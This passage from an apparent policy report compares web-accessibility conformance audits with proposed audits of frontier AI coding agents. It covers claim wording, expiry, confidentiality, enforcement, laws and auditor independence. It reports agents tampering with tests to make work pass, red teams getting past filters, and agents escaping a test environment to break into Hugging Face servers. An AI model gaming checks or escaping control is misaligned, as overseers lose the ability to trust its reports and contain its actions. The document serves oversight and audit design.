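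Above all, a summary of an outside audit needs to state the audit's scope clearly. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced assessments by four outside organisations. Within three weeks one of them, Apollo Research, complained that OpenAI had reduced Apollo's assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). If the narrow scope stands, "Apollo assessed OpenAI's training" would be a misleading summary. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) reports that several leading developers have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, so more summaries should follow soon.

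### When a claim should end

The sample certificate in WebAIM's *Verification of Conformance* covers only the pages WebAIM sampled and excludes anything the owner changed after a given date. WebAIM also states that it is confident in the developers' ability and willingness to maintain conformance. An AI auditor should leave out such a sentence because it is an impression from working with the developers, and readers may take it for a finding.

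A cut-off date works less well for AI, since customers can't see when a developer changes a model. Brundage and colleagues propose that findings lapse when their conditions change. Each certification would then have to list those conditions, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the system, and define which changes are large enough to matter. After such a change, the certification would be flagged or downgraded until the auditor had completed a review. Developers would warn auditors of changes in advance. Certificates in aviation and information security already depend on conditions in a similar way, but the systems they cover change less often.

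For the coding agent, different events affect different requirements:

| Event | R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | Ends | Ends | Continues; the next audit examines the release |
| New tool or permission | Ends | Ends | Continues |
| Weaker or altered safeguard | Continues, unless the change affects how the agent reports its work | Suspended until the auditor retests | Continues; weakening a safeguard counts as a release |
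| Serious incident | Suspended if the agent gave a false report | Suspended if the agent helped an attacker | Suspended if a release decision contributed |

Every claim should also have an expiry date, because attackers improve even if the agent stays the same. Six months seems reasonable for R2, and a year for R3, since Brundage and colleagues suggest examining slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year.

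If any change to a safeguard suspended the claim, a developer that discovered a weakness might delay the repair to keep its label. An urgent repair should therefore leave the claim in force for a few days while the auditor repeats the attacks that came closest to succeeding. Brundage and colleagues also warn auditors against overreacting to changes, and admit that nobody has agreed on how large a change must be to require a new review.

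Customers would need to know when a claim had ended. W3C suggests making claims machine-readable, which would be more useful here than it is for websites. A company that runs the agent overnight could have its software check the claim's status first and hold back the work if the status had changed.

### A claim for the coding agent

The claim below is for an invented agent. It follows the earlier test plan and includes the five parts WCAG requires in a conformance claim, plus the facts about testing that WCAG leaves out.

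| Part | Text of the claim |
|---|---|
| Claimant and auditor | The developer makes this claim. An independent firm did the audit, and the developer paid for it. |
| Dates | Claim: 1 March 2027. Testing: 5 October 2026 to 19 February 2027. |
| Standard | Coding Agent Standard, version 1.0, at its published address |
| Result | Meets R1 at baseline, R2 at baseline, and R3 |
| Danger level | High for cybersecurity; the auditor confirmed this |
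| Assurance | AAL-2. The auditor assumed that the records it sampled were representative and that the developer was not deceiving it. |
| Covered | Version 4.2 with its standard instructions, file and command tools, and safety filters |
| Not covered | Versions adapted for particular customers; stolen copies of the model |
| Relied on | For R1, the agent's final message to the user; for R2, the safety filters and account checks |
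| R1 evidence | Confirmed tampering in 0 of 1,000 solvable tasks, 3 of 1,000 impossible tasks and 2 of 1,000 sampled customer tasks. The software caught 90 of 100 planted cases. Baseline is suitable only where people review the agent's code. |
| R2 evidence | Ten teams of three had 100 hours each and could use any language. None obtained serious help from the complete product. Two did with the filters off. |
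| R3 evidence | Seven releases in 2026, three of them internal. Two required a decision, and the head of safety made both before release. Staff finished one set of tests three days late, but before the release. |
| Withheld | Test tasks and attack methods. A government testing body has seen both and confirms that the claim describes them fairly. |
| Ends | 1 September 2027 for R1 and R2, and 1 March 2028 for R3, or earlier if an event listed in the standard occurs |

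One statement of partial conformance goes with it:

> The agent does not meet R1 when it can use tools that a customer has connected. It would meet R1 at baseline if the customer disconnected every tool listed under "Added by you" in the settings.

"Does not meet" may be an unfair description of an agent that nobody has tested with those tools. But the developer can't promise that the agent meets R1, and customers can see from the wording exactly what to disconnect.

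The claim gives counts so that customers can see how close the result was. One more case of tampering among the impossible tasks would have meant a fail. The entry for R3 names the role of the person who decides because developers' safety frameworks sometimes lack clear decision authority, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The entry also includes the seven releases and the late tests, which an assertion under W3C's WCAG 3 draft could leave out.

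Testing took four and a half months. If the developer had released version 4.3 in January, the claim would have covered a version that few customers still used. The auditor could then keep the R3 findings and repeat R1 in about three weeks, nearly all of it spent reading logs. R2 would take longer, and the claim should list it as "under review" until the teams had finished.

### What can stay confidential

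Working attacks and test tasks have to stay private. Developers also have legitimate trade secrets, and they may give auditors less access if anything they share could become public. But a reader who sees only "the agent passed" has to trust both the auditor and whoever edited the report.

McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a developer leave out sensitive details, show them to an independent third party such as a government institute, and publish a statement from that party. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. The company could publish a summary that the auditor confirms is fair. Both arrangements help against a developer that exaggerates. The public still can't check the hidden evidence, but it can hold a second organisation responsible.

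These arrangements work only if the developer doesn't control what the third party may publish. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits*, an account of a Reuters investigation in October 2026, reports that both companies had tried to get this control. Anthropic acknowledged approving reports by new evaluators, and OpenAI said its cuts protected confidential information. Some of those cuts may well have been justified, but an outsider can't tell, because a cut that protects a trade secret looks the same as one that removes an embarrassing result.

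The standard should therefore specify in advance what a developer can never withhold. That should include everything in the example claim, because none of it would help an attacker much or reveal how the developer built the model. The weakness with the filters off is the hardest case, because it shows attackers where to concentrate. But customers need to know that they depend on a single layer of protection, and there is no hint in the claim of how to get past that layer. If a weakness were easy to exploit, the auditor could delay publishing it for a fixed period to give the developer time to fix it, and suspend the R2 claim if it wasn't fixed by then.

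For everything else, the auditor should decide what to leave out, and an arbitrator should settle any dispute with the developer. The auditor can often disclose part of a sensitive item. Reed and colleagues note that a single sample question, with dangerous details removed if necessary, shows readers what a private test measures without revealing the rest. For R1, publishing one impossible task and the log of one confirmed case of tampering would let a customer judge whether the auditor's idea of tampering matched their own.

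## Checking claims and enforcing the standard

The sample claim for the coding agent names an auditor and gives the number of tampered runs and an expiry date, but a dishonest developer could make up all of this. W3C does not verify claims, so checking falls to governments, buyers and courts. W3C took the same approach when WCAG was new. In July 2000 a member of the public asked what to do about a false conformance logo. Jacobs (2000) replied for W3C, "We don't have a formal policy for addressing false claims", and added that W3C stays out of such disputes by default. W3C later explained on its logo page that its logos for version 2.0 did not depend on an automated test.

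### How the UK monitors public websites

UK law requires most public bodies to make their websites and apps accessible, and the Government Digital Service (GDS) audits them at two depths. GDS's *Accessibility monitoring of public sector websites and mobile apps* (2024) covers January 2022 to September 2024.

For a simplified audit, the auditor picks a small sample of pages, including the home page and, if possible, a form and a PDF. The auditor runs the axe checker on each page and confirms the serious errors by hand. The auditor then checks for a few common barriers that software tends to miss by moving through the page with the Tab key, enlarging it to 400 per cent, and looking for videos without alternatives and moving content that a user can't pause.

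A detailed audit covers more pages and, where possible, at least one service from start to finish. The auditor tests them against every Level A and AA criterion, using assistive technology as well as software. After either kind of audit, the organisation normally has 12 weeks to fix the faults. GDS then retests the faults it reported and passes the case to an equality body, which can enforce the law.

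| Type of audit | Number tested | Issues found | Issues fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified | 1,151 websites | 26,171 | 13,882 (53%) |
| Detailed | 52 websites | 2,736 | 1,857 (68%) |
| Mobile app | 21 apps | 880 | 743 (84%) |
| Total | 1,224 | 29,787 | 16,482 (55%) |

The 53 per cent is a conservative figure, because GDS never retested 8,596 of the issues from simplified audits, either because the page or site had gone or because the organisation hadn't replied. Organisations had fixed 79 per cent of the issues it did retest. Nearly every site needed fixes, since only ten of the 1,151 given a simplified audit had no issues and none of the 52 given a detailed audit passed.

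Further correspondence more than doubled the number of sites in simplified audits that had fixed their issues or had a short-term plan to do so, from 303 after 12 weeks to 640. In the Government Digital Service's *How organisations respond to accessibility monitoring* (2023), the communications manager of one small organisation says the audit was "disappointing to receive" but sped up work that had been dragging on, because it set a deadline. Enforcement was mostly by letter. The Equality and Human Rights Commission wrote to 93 public bodies in England and Wales, and 66 complied without further action. The other cases were still open.

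The evidence that the improvements last is weaker. GDS compared 47 sites that had simplified audits in both periods, and the average number of issues per page fell from 3.3 to 2.0. But the number of sites with an acceptable outcome stayed at 23, because six improved and six got worse. GDS has seen knowledge of accessibility disappear when staff leave or change roles. An AI developer's procedure for halting a release could decay in the same way, which is a reason to audit R3 every year, even at a company that has passed.

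The audits also checked the claims organisations made in their accessibility statements. Only 8 per cent of the sites in simplified audits had a fully compliant statement at the start, compared with 65 per cent at the end. Some original statements left out required wording, and others did not mention faults that GDS then found.

### Rules and deadlines in the EU and the United States

The UK took its audit types from the European Union and kept them after leaving. The National Disability Authority's *Summary of Ireland's Monitoring 2022-2024* names the two EU measures involved: a 2016 directive on public-sector websites and apps, and a 2018 decision on how countries monitor them. For the first two monitoring periods, the decision required simplified checks on at least two websites per 100,000 inhabitants plus 75 more, and in-depth checks on ten websites plus 5 per cent of the simplified-check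 minimum. A country of ten million people therefore had to do simplified checks on at least 275 sites and in-depth checks on about 24. The European Accessibility Act extends accessibility duties to private businesses such as online shops and banks. It has applied since 28 June 2025, with some transitional periods lasting until 2030.

The US Department of Justice has struggled to keep a deadline. It first proposed web rules for state and local governments in 2010, withdrew the proposal in 2017, and adopted a final rule in 2024 that requires WCAG 2.1 at AA. The first compliance date was 24 April 2026. Four days before that date, the department's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) gave all covered governments another year. Those serving 50,000 people or more now have until 26 April 2027, and smaller ones and special districts have until 26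 April 2028. The department cited universities and small governments that lacked the money and technical staff to comply in time. The National Association of Counties' *DOJ rule grants extension on ADA web-based accessibility requirements* (2026) reports that the department also plans to look for ways to make compliance cheaper.

The larger governments will thus have had nearly 17 years between the first proposal and the deadline. The delay harms disabled people, but the criteria still make sense because web pages in 2027 will have much the same faults as in 2010. A requirement for AI safeguards would be useless if it were written 17 years before anyone had to meet it.

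Buyers can act sooner than regulators. The US rule also covers content that a government provides through contractors, so a city that buys an inaccessible payment system can break the rule even if it didn't build the system. Sims (2026), in *Extended ADA Title II deadline demands a focus on procurement*, treats the new dates as a tight timetable and urges governments to focus on what they buy. Brundage and colleagues want public purchasers to require audits of frontier AI too, with the strongest requirements in fields such as health and defence. They also suggest that government contracts require AI companies to carry explicit insurance for AI risks. Insurers would then have a good reason to read the audit reports, because they would have to pay for a disaster.

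### The accessiBe case

The company accessiBe sold accessWidget, a plug-in that used AI to alter websites automatically. The law firm Fredrikson quotes an advertisement promising that any business could comply with WCAG "in 48 hours for only $490 per year". In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that such claims were false, misleading or unsubstantiated. According to its complaint, the plug-in sometimes failed to make basic parts of a page accessible, including menus, headings, tables and images. The FTC also accused the company of presenting paid articles and reviews as independent opinions.

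The FTC's final order settled the case. It required accessiBe to pay $1 million and barred it from claiming, without evidence, that its automated products can make any website conform or keep it conformant. Each breach of the order can bring a further penalty of up to $51,744. The $1 million equals about 2,000 annual subscriptions at the advertised price, so it may have done little to deter a company that sold widely. The restriction on future claims probably matters more.

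WCAG made the case easier to bring because the FTC could use its public criteria to show that the advertisements were wrong, though W3C had no part in enforcement. A claim about "any website" is false if the plug-in fails on one. If accessiBe had promised only "a better experience for everyone", the FTC would have found the claim much harder to disprove.

An AI standard would help regulators in the same way if its claims were specific. "Our agent is honest" is hard to disprove, but an investigator with the test logs can check a figure such as "three of 1,000 impossible tasks" by counting. If a developer says that none of ten expert teams obtained serious help, the investigator can ask the teams. Neither check would prove that the agent is safe, but a developer that invented the results would risk being caught.

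### What AI law requires in December 2026

Most AI laws so far rely on developers to test their own systems and disclose what they find. The table includes Illinois because it has the only US law that requires outside audits.

| Rule | Who tests | Who sees the results | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The developer and, with exceptions, outside evaluators | The EU's AI Office; in some cases the public gets a summary | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |
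| California, SB 53 | The developer; outside evaluators are optional | The public gets summaries; a state office gets summaries of risks from internal use | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | The developer | The public gets the safety framework; the state gets incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | The developer; from 2028, also an independent auditor each year | The public and the state get a summary and a redacted report | Civil penalties, with separate terms for later violations |
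| US voluntary framework | The federal government, before release | The federal government | None specific to false statements |

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. For the most capable models, its safety chapter requires testing by qualified independent evaluators as well as by the developer. A developer may skip the independent testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it has searched and can't find a qualified evaluator. The second exception could matter a great deal while there are only a few hundred specialists. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers, including for giving it misleading information. A company with a turnover of €1 billion could be fined €30 million.

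California's law took effect in January 2026. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments whenever it releases a new frontier model. The developer must also say how far outside evaluators took part, but it may report that none did. False or misleading statements about catastrophic risk are illegal unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* caps the penalty at $1 million per violation and lets only the Attorney General sue.

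The bill was once stricter. Late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and added the exception for good faith, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Developers with revenue of less than $500 million got lighter disclosure duties. For a company just above that line, the maximum penalty is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. An earlier version also had a duty involving outside auditors, which would have started only in 2030 to give the new industry time to grow, according to another Assembly analysis.

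A bigger weakness is that developers write the promises that the law holds them to. A company that pledges only "appropriate testing", rather than ten named tests, can hardly break its pledge. WCAG avoids this because site owners don't write the criteria. Supporters of the law reasonably answer that nobody yet knows enough to write good criteria for everyone. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, also supports letting companies design their own practices while government bodies check their claims. But it says California still needs to strengthen the organisations that would do the checking.

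New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, follows a similar model. Neither state requires an outside audit, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out.

Illinois will require annual audits of frontier AI developers from 1 January 2028, under an act the governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that the auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including the unredacted versions of published documents. The audit report must address whether the developer substantially complied with the act. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains that the developer must then publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send them to the state's emergency agency and Attorney General. The developer must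 keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years, according to DLA Piper (2026).

The act has no equivalent of WCAG for auditors to apply. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* quotes its requirement that auditors follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Such standards exist for financial audits but not for frontier AI audits. Unless someone writes them before 2028, each auditor will have to decide what they are, and developers will be able to choose the auditor whose interpretation they prefer.

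At the federal level, a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models for up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. That month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, and OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The government can therefore stop a release, which no standards body can do. But it has published no criteria comparable to WCAG's, so developers can't know in advance what will pass, and the public can't tell which requirements a released model met.

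### When the safety law does not fit the incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's SB 53 did not cover the attack, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The governor had vetoed a broader bill before signing SB 53, and Scott Wiener, the legislator behind both, calls the narrower coverage a mistake.

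The state used older laws. Its Attorney General subpoenaed OpenAI in September (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued in November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on unfair business practices law and public nuisance law. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, yet missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

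As in the accessiBe case, part of the dispute is whether a company's assurances were true. "Strict control" has no agreed meaning, so the lawyers will have to argue about what it should have included. With a written requirement for test environments, an auditor could have checked before the attack whether the agents had a route to the internet.

### Who pays the auditor, and who checks the auditor

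GDS chooses which websites to audit, and the public body that runs a site has no say in who audits it. A frontier AI developer usually hires its own evaluator. The Illinois act bars the auditor and the developer from holding a financial interest in each other, but the developer still hires and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to want another contract.

The small number of clients makes this worse. An accounting firm with 300 similar clients loses about 0.3 per cent of its income if one leaves, while an AI auditor with four loses a quarter. Even an honest auditor might hesitate to fail a client on a close call, such as a fourth case of tampering that two reviewers disagree about.

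Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard contract terms stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and that people moving between auditors and developers wait out a cooling-off period. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. One possibility is for an independent body to assign auditors and pay them from a levy on developers. Developers would still bear the cost but couldn't reward a lenient auditor with more work.

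Cooling-off periods would strain such a small field. Dean Ball, who contributed to both Brundage and colleagues' paper and the Carnegie report, now works at OpenAI. Another contributor to the Carnegie report has joined Anthropic, and a third has joined the California office that receives developers' risk summaries. These moves don't suggest misconduct, and a regulator needs people who understand the technology. But a two-year wait after each move would keep a noticeable share of qualified people out of the work.

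Accreditation would check that audit firms are competent. Brundage and colleagues suggest a programme with several tiers and specialist endorsements, so that a firm qualified to test cyber safeguards would not automatically be qualified to review governance. For the coding agent, R2 and R3 would need different endorsements. The programme could test applicants on planted cases, as the plan for R1 does with software. It should reject a firm that misses half the known tampering in a set of test logs.

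They also want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals. This non-profit organisation would write standards, inspect auditors' work and be able to revoke a firm's accreditation. Government would have final approval of the standards, but because the organisation would be private, it could hire and adapt faster than a ministry. DLA Piper reports that members of Congress have circulated a related idea in a discussion draft of the "Great American AI Act", under which the federal government would itself license the verification organisations that developers hire.

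This body would fill the largest gap in the WCAG template, because in most countries nobody inspects the people who test websites. But if only three firms can do an R2 audit, revoking one firm's accreditation removes a third of the capacity, so the body may be reluctant to do it. It should therefore also have milder penalties, such as making a firm pay for a second firm to repeat part of its audit.

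### Access and the OpenAI dismissals

An auditor's legal right to documents is of limited use if staff are afraid to explain them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports both sides' accounts of the dispute.

OpenAI says an investigation found they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It didn't explain what they had shared, but said its work requires a high degree of trust.

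The researchers accuse OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak says OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He says talking to METR was his job. Balesni worked with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI systems, and the researchers' letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. The researchers fear that how OpenAI communicated about the dismissals has discouraged other staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

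Outsiders cannot judge who is right without knowing what the three shared and what the policies allowed. A company is entitled to protect its secrets, even from an evaluator it has invited in, and an employee may honestly believe that a disclosure was part of the job. Either way, employees who are about to meet an auditor now have a reason to say less. This could be serious for R3, because auditors rely on interviews to find out whether the records of a release decision are complete.

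Whistleblower law may not help. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, SB 53 protects employees who report certain dangers or violations to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or certain colleagues, but not those who report to outside evaluators. Late amendments also removed protection for contractors.

The audit contract could settle most of this in advance. It should state which subjects staff may discuss with the auditor, name someone who can quickly approve anything else, and forbid the developer from punishing staff for answering the auditor honestly. Staff should be able to speak to the auditor without a manager present. If the developer dismisses someone who took part in the audit, the auditor should be able to ask why and, if the answer is unsatisfactory, report that its access was impaired. The developer could still dismiss staff for misconduct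 such as leaking model weights.

### Light checks on many and deep checks on a few

The British scheme works partly because there are so many websites. GDS can't examine them all in depth, but any public body might receive an audit, and the detailed audits show what the simplified ones miss. There are too few frontier developers for this. If 15 companies qualified and an overseer examined 4 per cent of them in depth, roughly the share of websites that got a detailed audit, it would usually examine one or none. A company it skipped might have the most dangerous model, so every frontier developer needs a deep audit.

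Auditors can't repeat all of this for every release, however. An enhanced R2 test takes about 20 person-years. If five developers each released two Critical models a year, those tests alone would occupy 200 specialists for the whole year, out of perhaps a few hundred in the field. The division between light and deep checks makes more sense within each company. Software could run R1 on every new version and compare the settings customers receive with those in the claim. An auditor could check approval dates against release dates in an afternoon. The expert teams would return for a new danger level, a major change to the safeguards or a serious incident, and for a few releases the auditor picks at random.

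The random choice is necessary because light checks are much less informative here than on websites. A simplified audit found faults on 99 per cent of sites, which was enough to start repairs. A light check of a frontier agent's safeguards will often find nothing, though skilled attackers may still get through. If clean results were enough to postpone the expert tests, developers would soon have safeguards that reliably passed the light check but might not stop those attackers.

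Unannounced audits would also help. GDS gives notice of a detailed audit but not of a simplified one, and it finds that some organisations start changing their sites while a detailed audit is under way. An auditor of a coding agent could open ordinary customer accounts under other names and run R1 without telling the developer. This would reveal whether the developer gives the auditor's official account a better-behaved version. The contract would have to permit this, and it wouldn't solve evaluation awareness, since the model might still recognise the tasks.

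GDS allows 12 weeks for repairs, which would suit some failures of R3, such as a procedure that doesn't name who decides. It would be far too long for R2, where the auditor should suspend the claim immediately after confirming a working attack.

The British approach would transfer more directly to the smaller companies that build coding agents on other developers' models. There may be hundreds of these companies, and they add their own instructions and tools, which can change how often an agent tampers with tests. An overseer could run a light automated version of R1 on all of these agents, have people closely examine a small random sample, and send each company a report with a deadline. The companies could rely on the model developer's R2 result only if they left its safeguards in place, which the light check should confirm.
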